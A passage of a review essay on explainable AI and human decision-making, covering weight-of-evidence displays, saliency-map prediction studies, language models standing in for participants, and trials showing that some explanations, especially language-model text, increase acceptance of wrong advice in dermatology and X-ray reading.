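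Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that picks out three reasonably likely diagnoses from seven but recommends none of them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then look at the evidence for melanoma in the same way. Miller cites a study in which trainee anaesthetists who formed an early hypothesis and looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Those who kept an open mind about every option did little better than those who fixed on one.

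One way to calculate such evidence is the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis $h$ and an observation $e$, it is

$$\log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose bleeding occurs in 40% of basal cell carcinomas and 10% of other lesions. The ratio is 4, so the weight for bleeding is +2, the base-2 logarithm of 4. If itching occurs in 10% of basal cell carcinomas and 20% of other lesions, its weight is −1. If the two symptoms are independent within each group, their weights can be added, and the total of +1 mildly favours basal cell carcinoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) combines such weights with visual features that people can recognise, and displays the evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses.

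Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the approach with weights of evidence in *Towards the New XAI*. People made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than with either a recommendation or an explanation alone. They also rejected slightly more good advice than people who got recommendations, as one would expect when the display no longer names a best answer.

Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort. He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to think. The weights come from the same kind of statistical model as a recommendation would. A doctor can use them to test a hypothesis, but still needs outside knowledge to tell whether the weights are right.

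### Explaining the user's likely mistake

Prudence needs to know what the user is thinking. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried to predict it instead of asking. Their task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One model scored the exercises with weights learned from an expert, and another learned from laypeople's answers which exercise people tend to choose. If $w$ holds the expert weights and $g(y)$ records how well exercise $y$ suits the person on each criterion, the explanation depends on

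$$\Delta = w \circ g(y_{\text{AI}}) - w \circ g(y_{\text{human}})$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying criterion by criterion. Positive entries are advantages of the AI's choice and negative ones are advantages of the likely human choice. A language model then turned the differences into prose. For a 62-year-old who wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, the display notes that many people would choose resistance training. It suggests pilates, which builds less muscle but does more for flexibility.

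The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with help, then another five alone. Their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five, measured what they had learned.

| | Right afterwards, without help | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the likely human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 43% | 59% |

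People who saw the predicted contrast learned significantly more than those who saw an ordinary explanation, and were about as accurate while they had help. The gain of eight points is less than half a question out of five, and nobody knows whether it lasts. Tests of reliance don't measure this gain, but it is still useful because someone who understands the task better is better able to check the next answer.

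Contrasting the AI's answer with an alternative didn't help people catch the AI's errors, but the test made this hard because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative on the screen was also wrong, and usually a worse choice. People who chose first and then read why the AI's answer was better than theirs also felt less competent and less free to decide.

### Why deciding first can backfire

In one experiment, people over-relied on an AI more when they made their own prediction before seeing its advice. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) analysed the decisions of 298 people who imagined working in a student support office. They saw the grades and backgrounds of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of the students. Half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and half made their own first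 and could then revise it. Those who predicted first were significantly more likely to accept wrong advice, with odds roughly 1.6 times as high. Explanations that highlighted the three most important facts made no significant difference.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put work into a case were more open to the AI's assessment of it, but they didn't test this directly. The stakes were imaginary. The AI made only four errors, the same four for everyone, so the result may partly depend on those particular students. They also cite earlier research that suggests the opposite, including a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had made their own diagnosis first.

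The result conflicts with the meal experiment less directly than it seems to. Over-reliance in that experiment was lower for three forcing designs taken together, so the experiment can't show that deciding first was what helped. Deciding first also reveals disagreements with the AI in both tasks, but people have a way to settle them only in the meal task. The AI's errors about meals came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so a second look at the photograph could show that something was missing from its list, whereas a second look at a student's grades can't show whether the student will graduate. This difference could explain why forcing failed to help with the students, though not why it did harm.

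The length of an experiment may matter as well. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, asked 47 people to identify the occupations described in 50 short biographies, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. As participants worked through the biographies, their over-reliance generally rose and they spent less and less time on each one. Splitting the work into ten short sessions produced no clear improvement, but participants found the repeated sessions annoying, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of boredom from that of growing trust in the AI.

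## Can people predict a model's output after seeing a saliency map?

The case for showing users which inputs mattered assumes that people can work out how a model behaves from highlighted regions. If they can, someone who has seen saliency maps for a few photographs of lighthouses should be able to predict how the classifier will label the next photograph. A calibrated score or an answer that users can check can be useful even if nobody can make such predictions. Forward simulation experiments test the assumption directly by asking people to predict the model's output.

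### Foreseeing a classifier's mistakes

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran an early test with 64 people with technical backgrounds. Participants looked at a new photograph and predicted whether a classifier would report a cat or, in other rounds, a horse. They could consult 12 similar photographs. The classifier had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three, and wrongly reported it in three. Half the participants saw saliency maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the new photograph. Half also saw the classifier's scores for the examples.

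People who saw saliency maps predicted the output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who did not. The difference was only just statistically significant, and showing people the scores made no significant difference. Both rates are poor, because the classifier was wrong on eight of the 14 test photographs, so always predicting an error would have been right 57% of the time.

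Participants did badly mainly because they overestimated the classifier's accuracy. They predicted that it would be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. Participants who saw maps correctly predicted only 43.8% of the missed animals and 49.2% of the false reports. Across all participants, with or without maps, the figures were 36.7% and 46.9%, compared with 79.4% for the photographs that the classifier got right. The maps seem to have helped most with missed animals, though Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't allow firm conclusions about each type of outcome.

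The maps did change what people noticed. When asked what the classifier responded to, participants with maps mostly named things that a map can highlight, such as ears and legs (83.9% of the features they mentioned, against 54.6% without maps). In one example, the map for a correctly recognised train highlighted the rails. But to predict the classifier's output for another photograph, a person also has to know how much the rails count, whether they still count from a different angle, and what happens when they are hidden. A map for a missed animal highlights almost nothing, so it can't show what the classifier would have had to detect to recognise the animal. Brightness and contrast may also affect the output, but a map can't highlight them because they are properties of the whole photograph.

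### Predicting the predictor

Colin and colleagues call their participants "meta-predictors" because they predict a model's output. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of about 720. In each of three rounds, participants studied five examples and predicted the model's output for seven new images. The usefulness score divides the accuracy of people who trained with maps by that of people who trained without them, so a value above 1 means that the maps helped. The overall score combines the three rounds.

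Colin and colleagues tested six attribution methods on three problems. The first was a husky and wolf classifier that relied on the background, as in the LIME paper. The second classifier distinguished two plant families with similarly shaped leaves, so the clues were in details such as the veins and edges. The third was an ordinary image classifier that often confused two species of fox. In the first and third problems, the classifier was wrong on half the images. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds, with the usefulness score in brackets.

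| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% (1.34) | 83% (1.10) | 54% (0.90) |
| SmoothGrad | 74% (1.20) | 85% (1.13) | 56% (0.93) |
| Simple gradient map | 66% (1.06) | 85% (1.13) | 60% (1.00) |
| Fake map | 59% (0.95) | 77% (1.02) | 56% (0.94) |

Grad-CAM greatly helped participants predict the model's output for huskies and wolves. This is much stronger evidence than the original husky experiment, because this study had a control group and its participants were not machine-learning students. A different set of methods clearly helped with the leaves. The simple gradient map, which did little for the huskies, was among the best for leaves, while Grad-CAM's advantage was not statistically significant. None of the six methods helped with the foxes.

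Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. Snow is easy to recognise once a map highlights it. But if a map highlights a fox's ears, which both species have, the classifier might be responding to their width or to how pointed they are. To test this, they used software to measure how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more alike the regions were, the less the maps helped, and the foxes' regions were very alike. The explanation is plausible, but a pattern across only three image collections can't establish it.

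### Choosing between four maps

Colin and colleagues removed the maps before the test. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used an easier task in which the maps stayed on the screen. It included 19 studies with 50 online workers each. In one task, participants saw a photograph with four heat maps, one for each possible label, and had to say which label the model had chosen. The labels were unnamed, so participants could go only by the maps. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

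With Grad-CAM maps of birds, people identified the model's choice 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. With photographs of everyday objects, the figures fell to 48.0% and 35.6%. The BagNet classifier adds up the evidence in each label's heat map and picks the label with the highest total, so participants only had to find the map with the most red. Even so, they managed this for only 50.4% of the birds that the model got right and 30.0% of those it got wrong, presumably because the maps for the leading labels looked so similar.

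Being able to identify the model's choice also didn't mean that people could tell whether it was correct. When asked which of the four labels was correct, people shown Grad-CAM maps of birds were right 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, which is no better than guessing. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird classifiers, scores people's ability to name the bird separately from their ability to predict the model's answer, because a person can do either without the other.

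In another task, Kim and colleagues showed participants one prediction at a time with its explanation. With Grad-CAM, participants believed 72.4% of the correct bird predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. They rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good", and lowered the rating slightly after learning how they had done. They still valued the explanations. For a high-risk use, they required on average an extra 10.9 percentage points of accuracy before they would switch to a model without explanations.

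HIVE also tested models that explain their answers with prototypes, but it simplified those explanations considerably. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the simplified version hid the models' similarity values and no longer matched how they classify an image. The heat map results don't have this problem, but they have no comparison group without maps, since people with neither maps nor label names could only have guessed. The results show that the maps carry some information, but not that they would add anything to an ordinary display with a named label.

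### Tasks about the model and tasks about the image

Of the 68 user studies in Müller's review, 47 compared saliency maps with a baseline without explanations. Of those 47, 55.3% found benefits, 29.8% found costs and 70.2% found null effects. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study can count in several categories. For example, one that found an overall benefit but a cost in one condition counts in both, regardless of effect size. Müller therefore warns against reading much into the totals and looks at what people were asked to do.

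Saliency maps were more often useful in tasks about the model, such as predicting its output or detecting a bias, than in tasks about the image, such as naming a bird or deciding whether a scan shows a tumour. The most consistent benefits were in detecting bias. None of the studies that asked people to predict the model's output found a benefit in every condition. Two found that maps didn't help, one found that they did harm, and in several others the result depended on the method, the type of image or whether the model was right.

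People can miss a classifier's bias in a saliency map when it is less obvious than a reliance on snow to identify wolves. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an experiment in which 50 online workers used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier. The classifiers had been trained on photographs with captions printed on them, and some relied on the caption more than others. The workers answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

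The maps rarely helped people with tasks about the image. They didn't help people classify everyday objects, tell similar birds apart or, in most cases, read medical images. The few benefits for ordinary classification came mostly from studies, including HIVE, that compared people's performance with random guessing. However, when people were training to tell similar categories apart, maps that pointed out the distinguishing details helped them do better on later images.

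In tasks about the model, maps helped mostly when the model was wrong. People tend to assume that images they find easy are also easy for a classifier, and a highlight on the wrong object can correct this. Maps helped in tasks about the image only when the model was right, since a map of a wrong answer directs attention to the wrong place.

This division explains the findings better than the choice of attribution method does, but its groups overlap. Müller points out that asking people whether an image matches a word can in practice be the same task as asking whether they accept a model's label, yet the review puts the two in different groups. The underlying studies also vary in quality. Only about half reported any statistical analysis of how people performed, and the review deliberately excluded none for poor quality.

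### Why automatic quality scores don't predict the benefit

Developers usually judge saliency maps without testing them on people. Some scores compare the map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. In the *pointing game*, for example, a map passes if its brightest point falls inside the outline. Other scores test faithfulness by changing the image. The *deletion* test removes pixels from most to least important according to the map, and records how fast the model's score for the label falls. A steep fall suggests that the map highlighted the pixels that mattered.

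Neither kind of automatic score has been a good guide to what helps people. Colin and colleagues found no positive link between deletion scores and usefulness (if anything, it was slightly negative), and some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were the least useful. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well Grad-CAM maps matched the object and how much people believed the prediction. Kares, Speith and colleagues compared three methods in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), using people's ratings, people's performance and automatic scores, and found that the best method depended on the type of evaluation.

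The scores are part of the problem. An object's outline shows where the object is, which may not be where the model found its evidence. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that if a classifier relies on the background, a faithful map gets a low score for location. A map that correctly highlights the snow behind a wolf would fail the pointing game, even though it would help someone foresee the classifier's errors. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) adds that people make the same mistake when they call such a map "bad" because it isn't the one they expected. Deletion tests don't need an outline, but they feed the model damaged images unlike anything it has seen, so the model's score may drop because of the damage. The same paper reports that even a map of random values can do well on such tests.

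Even a perfect faithfulness score doesn't measure how people use a saliency map. The fox maps could be completely accurate about which parts of the image the classifier used and still not show what distinguished the two species. Müller found that even badly distorted maps often had little effect on performance, which makes sense if people needed to know something other than where the evidence was. Faithfulness may still matter, but comparing attribution methods can't isolate its effect because their maps also differ in detail and clutter.

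### Varying only the accuracy of the heat map

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, isolated that effect by inventing both the model and its explanations. Their simulated AI sorted jagged curves into two classes based on one short stretch of each curve, which had a peak for class A and a valley for class B. The rest of the curve was random and had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could hardly find the important stretch without help. A heat map showed them where it was, but they had to work out the peak-or-valley rule themselves.

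The 200 participants each made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Four groups saw heat maps that looked alike but overlapped with the important stretch by different amounts.

| Overlap of the heat map with the important stretch | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that matched the AI | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |
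| People who could name the rule | 14 of 51 | 17 of 51 | 4 of 50 | 2 of 48 |

The accuracy of a saliency map matters, at least up to a point. People did clearly worse with an overlap of 70% than with a perfect map, but lowering the overlap to 55% made no further meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A study that compares two methods with similar faithfulness scores could easily find no difference between them, even if large errors do harm.

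Many people who saw the perfect maps performed close to chance, even though the maps were completely accurate and the rule behind them was simple. Only 23 of the 51 predicted at least 80% of the test curves correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. The other 11 may have learned to use the map without understanding the AI, or may have been unable to put such a pattern into words. When asked what the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the heat map, saying for example that the AI focused on the "hot areas".

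The artificial task also has drawbacks. People couldn't use their knowledge of animals or scans, which might have helped them interpret a highlight. Everyone saw a heat map of some kind, so the experiment can't show whether the poor maps misled people or just gave them nothing useful. And because the simulated AI was always right, an accurate map always pointed to the correct evidence. In practice, an accurate map of a bad model points to the wrong evidence, and users have to recognise that.

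Many recent evaluations of saliency maps don't test whether people can predict the model's output. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) had 43 people name an object from its heat map and choose the clearest of several maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether a map gave them enough information to understand the model's decision and whether they trusted it. Baer and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about such ratings. In the two groups with the least accurate maps, people's predictions were close to guessing, yet 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect maps. Ratings were related to performance only in the perfect-map group, and mostly among the people who predicted well.

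### Language models in place of participants

Researchers also use prediction tests for other explanations, including LIME and SHAP charts and the explanations language models write about themselves. To run many tests cheaply, some now replace the participants with a language model. This model receives examples of a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and predicts the classifier's output on new texts. If the explanations improve its predictions, researchers take this as a sign that the explanations would help people.

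Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models standing in for human users can largely bypass the explanations. They tested four models on tasks such as identifying someone's profession from a short biography. The explanations included word highlights from LIME, lists of concepts the classifier had learned, and written justifications. The explanations brought only small gains for three of the four models, and the pattern was reversed for the fourth.

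The simulated users seem mostly to have done the classifier's task themselves. The classifier was wrong on half the test texts, so a simulated user that always gave the correct class would match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, a simulated user that saw only the task and the class names matched it more than 70% of the time. It must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any examples of its behaviour, which can happen if the same texts mislead both. The quality of the explanations also made surprisingly little difference. For one set of professions, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" and counted this as evidence against the class. Simulated users scored 71.2% with both methods.

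Hiding the class names stops a language model from answering "surgeon", since its only options are "Class 0" and "Class 1", but an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues showed this with an explanation that deliberately gave only the name of each class, matching "Class 0" with "surgeon". It beat every real concept-based method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

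People take similar shortcuts. Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants expected the classifier to recognise most of the animals. The remedies are similar too. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors, using tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge, and adding an empty explanation as a check. They simulated users with fairly small language models, which had at most 15 billion parameters and did not write reasoning text. Larger models might make better use of an explanation, but they would also do the task better without one. The cost of human participants may not be the main obstacle to studies with people. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a Grad-CAM study with 50 people, and say the real obstacles are the time and expertise needed to design a good test.

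## Do displays lead people to accept wrong answers?

People who can't predict a model's output can still use it well if they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. A display helps only if it makes them better at telling the two apart. If it merely makes the model more persuasive, they will accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Their average accuracy may then rise along with their over-reliance.

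### Why accuracy and over-reliance can rise together

Suppose again that a model gets 80 of 100 cases right and a person working alone gets 70. Both are right on 56 cases and both are wrong on 6. The advice can help the person only on the 24 cases where the model alone is right, and hurt only on the 14 where the person alone is right. If they side with the model in a random half of these disagreements, they gain 12 right answers and lose 7, for a total of 75. If a more persuasive display leads them to side with it every time, they gain 24 and lose 14, for a total of 80. The more persuasive display therefore raises their score by five but also doubles the number of right answers they give up.

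More generally, let $a$ be the model's accuracy and $h$ the person's. Let $u$ be the share of cases where only the model is right and $v$ the share where only the person is, so that $a - h = u - v$. If the person switches to the model's answer at a rate of $r$ in the first group and $w$ in the second, their accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = ru - wv$$

A selective person has a much higher $r$ than $w$. For someone who can't tell good advice from bad, both rates have the same value $s$, and

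$$\Delta = s(u - v) = s(a - h)$$

Raising $s$ therefore increases average accuracy if the model is more accurate than the person, has no effect if they are equally accurate, and lowers average accuracy if the model is less accurate.

### Four displays for the same skin images

The most direct comparison of displays is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that led to an article in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the study, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole). After reading a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, each participant judged 12 images with advice from a classifier that was right about ten and wrong about two.

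Each participant saw one of four displays. One showed only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. The others explained the prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images with the same label, or a few bullet points of text. GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images, wrote the text. Xu and colleagues sent it each photograph with the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that diagnosis to a lay person. The text was therefore an argument for the diagnosis, written without any information about how the classifier had reached it.

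About half the participants judged each image alone before they saw the advice, so their two answers show what the advice changed. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Display | Advice right | Advice wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
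| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The task had only two possible answers, so any drop in accuracy when the classifier was wrong means that people accepted its wrong answers more often. The display with the best average accuracy therefore also led people to accept the most errors. Average accuracy still rose because the classifier was right five times as often as it was wrong and was more accurate than the participants. They got 69.7% right alone and 75.8% with its help, while copying its every answer would have given 83.3%.

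A rough calculation suggests that the text did little to make people selective about which advice they followed. Suppose 70% of participants' first answers were right, both on images the classifier got right and on those it got wrong. When the advice was right, 30% of first answers disagreed with it, and participants changed about 45% of those to match it after seeing the text, compared with 29% after seeing only the prediction and confidence. When the advice was wrong, 70% of first answers disagreed with it, and participants changed about 30% of those to match it with the text, compared with 21% without it. On these assumptions, the text made people roughly 50% more likely to switch to the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The images that the classifier got wrong were probably harder for people too, so the true rates will differ somewhat.

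Each display clearly improved overall accuracy, but most of the differences between displays are not statistically reliable. When the advice was right, the text's lead over the prediction and confidence could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), and so could its larger loss when the advice was wrong (p = 0.11). The text's differences from the heat maps and similar images were no more certain. The only reliable difference is in the gap between right and wrong advice, which was 34.5 points with the text and 23.2 with the prediction and confidence (p = 0.03). The same test found no significant difference for heat maps or similar images.

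The evidence is weak because each person saw only two images with wrong advice. With perhaps 80 people per display in the group that judged first, each figure in the "advice wrong" column is based on about 160 judgements. The steady progression down the table suggests that heat maps and similar images may cause more over-reliance than a confidence score, but the trial doesn't establish this.

Taking the table's figures at face value, the text raises accuracy by 4.8 points when the advice is right and lowers it by 6.5 when the advice is wrong, compared with the simplest display. Average accuracy would therefore be higher with the text for any classifier that is right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who looks only at that average would choose the text for almost any useful classifier.

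That average also gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight. Nearly all the improvement in the trial came from ordinary moles, which people mistook for cancer less often when they had the advice. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points on ordinary moles but only 0.5 points on melanomas, a change indistinguishable from zero.

### Good explanations of wrong answers

Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was, whether a heat map, a set of similar images or text, but they agreed only moderately. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, text raised accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps and 9 points more than similar images. When the advice was right and the explanation was good, accuracy did not differ reliably between the three. People seem to reject correct advice when the heat map is poor but accept it even when the text is poor.

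When the advice was wrong, text and heat maps differed reliably only among the explanations that the dermatologists had rated highly, where text lowered accuracy by 12 points more than heat maps did. Three of the eight comparisons were significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, so one or two of those results may be due to chance.

An explanation can describe an image correctly and still support the wrong diagnosis. In one case, the classifier labelled an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and the accompanying text cited the mole's asymmetry, which is a warning sign of melanoma but also occurs in some harmless moles. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but often cited criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly. A dermatologist would know how much weight to give such a sign, but a lay person who has just learned that asymmetry is suspicious has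 good reason to believe the diagnosis.

When the advice was wrong, people's confidence also matched their accuracy less well with the text than with the other displays. The instruction to GPT-4V to give a short list of only the criteria it was certain of may have contributed, because it favours a confident tone. Text that mentioned the evidence against the diagnosis might have had a different effect.

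### The physicians' results

In a much harder task, Xu and colleagues showed 153 primary care physicians photographs of various skin diseases and had them type in their three most likely diagnoses. The classifier was right in about 79% of cases. Physicians working alone put the right disease first 11.5% of the time, and advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

The displays ranked in nearly the opposite order for physicians and lay people. Physicians gained 25.8 points with the prediction and confidence, 21.6 with heat maps, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with text, although none of these differences was significant. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy changed by about two points at most. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a university news article by Zewe, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis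 in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the same explanation to form an opinion.

That may well be true, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Physicians who were right 11.5% of the time had little accuracy to lose. And with hundreds of possible diagnoses, a physician can replace their own wrong answer with the classifier's wrong answer without changing their score. Lay people had only two options, so every switch to the classifier's wrong answer counted as an error, while most such switches by physicians left their scores unchanged.

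A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative, because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues classed people as "deferential" if they gave right answers only where the classifier did. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential people was significantly lower among physicians than among students (by 6.7 percentage points) and among people who knew more about skin disease (by 7.3 points). Expertise seems to protect people, though by less than the nearly flat accuracy figures suggest.

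Physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy better with the text (a correlation of 0.49) than when they worked alone (0.08). Explanations can also improve specialists' accuracy slightly, as in the later melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues.

### Seeing the advice first

The other half of the participants saw the advice together with the image, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Among both lay people and physicians, their final accuracy was almost the same as that of participants who had judged each image before seeing the advice. Lay people's accuracy barely changed after the advice was hidden, so they had evidently already made up their minds.

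The preprint's abstract nevertheless reports worse outcomes when people saw wrong advice first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, likewise describes clinicians as noticeably more likely to defer in that case. The claim rests largely on the share of deferential people. When the advice came first, this share was 8.4 points higher on average among lay people and 19 points higher among physicians with the text, but neither difference was significant after adjustment. The experiment on student dropout found more over-reliance among people who decided first, so the effect of the order remains unsettled.

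Xu and colleagues also found that deferential lay people had been less accurate from the start, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the others. They conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But this result comes partly from how deference was defined. People counted as deferential if they ended up wrong on both images with wrong advice, which includes anyone who would have got both wrong without help. Such people tend to have lower starting scores whether or not they defer.

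### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested text and heat maps separately and together. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each examined 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's suggested finding alone, or the finding with a Grad-CAM map, with text, or with both. Participants judged whether the suggested finding, such as pneumonia, was definitely present, maybe present or absent. The same classifier made all the suggestions and was right 70% of the time, but participants believed they were working with four different systems.

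Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. But when the suggestion was wrong, people shown text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those shown maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those shown both. The text-only group agreed with the AI on 67.3% of all cases, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. Like the lay people in the skin trial, these doctors and students accepted more errors when the explanation was in words. They may look less resilient than the primary care physicians partly because they judged only one suggested finding, so they could not switch unnoticed from one wrong answer to another.

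Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, which allowed Kayser and colleagues to separate the quality of the explanation from that of the AI's suggestion. For example, a text may accurately describe a cloudy patch in the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Correct explanations helped when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, they did harm, because people who read relatively correct text were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw no explanation.

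Poor explanations instead made people less likely to accept a suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. This effect was weaker for text than for maps. When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, people shown text were 6.6 points more accurate than people shown maps, because they were less inclined to reject the suggestion.

The combination of text and map did best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. This may be because people could check the text against the highlighted area. When the two didn't match in quality, the combination tended to lower accuracy, and a developer can't arrange for explanations to be good only when the answer is right. The reported p-values don't account for the number of comparisons.

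Participants did not recognise that they accepted more wrong suggestions with text. On average, they ranked text first of the four displays and maps last. They also judged the system with maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Haste does not explain the extra agreement with wrong suggestions, because participants spent longer on each X-ray with text (43 seconds) than with no explanation (36 seconds).

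### When the model is no better than the person

In the skin trial, lay people could improve just by agreeing with the classifier more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out the same problem in earlier research. It lists eight studies in which explanations improved people's accuracy, but in all eight the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. In one of them, on fake hotel reviews, people got 51.1% right alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI alone got 87.0%.

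Their own experiments, with 1,626 online workers, used questions on which people and AI were about equally accurate. In two tasks, workers decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, and the AI was right on 84% of each. The third task used questions from the American law-school admission test, and the AI was right on 65% of them. Workers earned a bonus for getting more than 90% of the reviews right, so they couldn't earn it by copying the AI.

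With the baseline display, which showed the AI's answer and its confidence, people judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. If they had always agreed with the AI, they would have got only 84% right, so they must have chosen fairly well when to agree. The confidence scores may have helped them do this, but so may learning after each question whether they had been right, and no group saw the AI's answers without scores.

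Adding highlights to the words that supported the AI's answer did not significantly change accuracy on any of the three tasks. Accuracy on the beer reviews was 88% with the highlights. On beer reviews and law-school questions, people who saw these explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if the explanations had simply made its answers more persuasive. Because people and the AI were equally accurate, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the overall average.

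Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people shown highlights were 5 points more accurate than people shown only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and may have learned to rely on it less. An explanation may therefore be less dangerous when people can easily see that the answer is wrong.

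People were about as accurate on reviews with highlights chosen by a person as with highlights computed by LIME. Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive display, which highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was below its median and for only one answer otherwise. People agreed less often with uncertain answers, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve. To benefit from doubting the AI, they had to find the right answer themselves, and they still had to catch the errors it made with high confidence. Even so, on beer reviews, 70% found the AI useful with the adaptive display and human-chosen highlights, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence.

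### Confidence compared with the type of explanation

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, used data from two of their earlier experiments to compare the effects of confidence and explanations. The 242 participants saw a prediction and a confidence score when deciding whether to approve loans or shortlist job applicants. Some also saw feature attributions for the applicant. Others saw what the paper calls a model-centric explanation, such as a rule or a summary of the model's general behaviour.

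When the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a right decision by 2.8. For people with model-centric explanations, this corresponds to a rise in right decisions from about 49% to 73%. Feature attributions multiplied the odds by about 1.5. Confidence was the stronger predictor, but the high-confidence applications may also have been easier to judge. Because everyone saw a score, the analysis can't separate the effect of seeing it from the effect of the application itself. Miscalibrated labels do the most harm when people accept wrong answers given with high confidence, and the analysis doesn't show how often that happened.

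Cau and Spano measured over-reliance only on wrong predictions with low confidence. Feature attributions seemed to reduce it from about 28% to 11% among people who don't much enjoy demanding mental work, and to raise it from 17% to 24% among those who do. If the effect is real, the same explanation would protect some users and mislead others. But the result rests on only 133 decisions, with a p-value of 0.041. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the paper's own statistical model, which implies rates of 60% to 80% for the hiring task. The finding needs to be tested in a larger experiment before designers tailor displays to personality.

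### The results of 106 experiments

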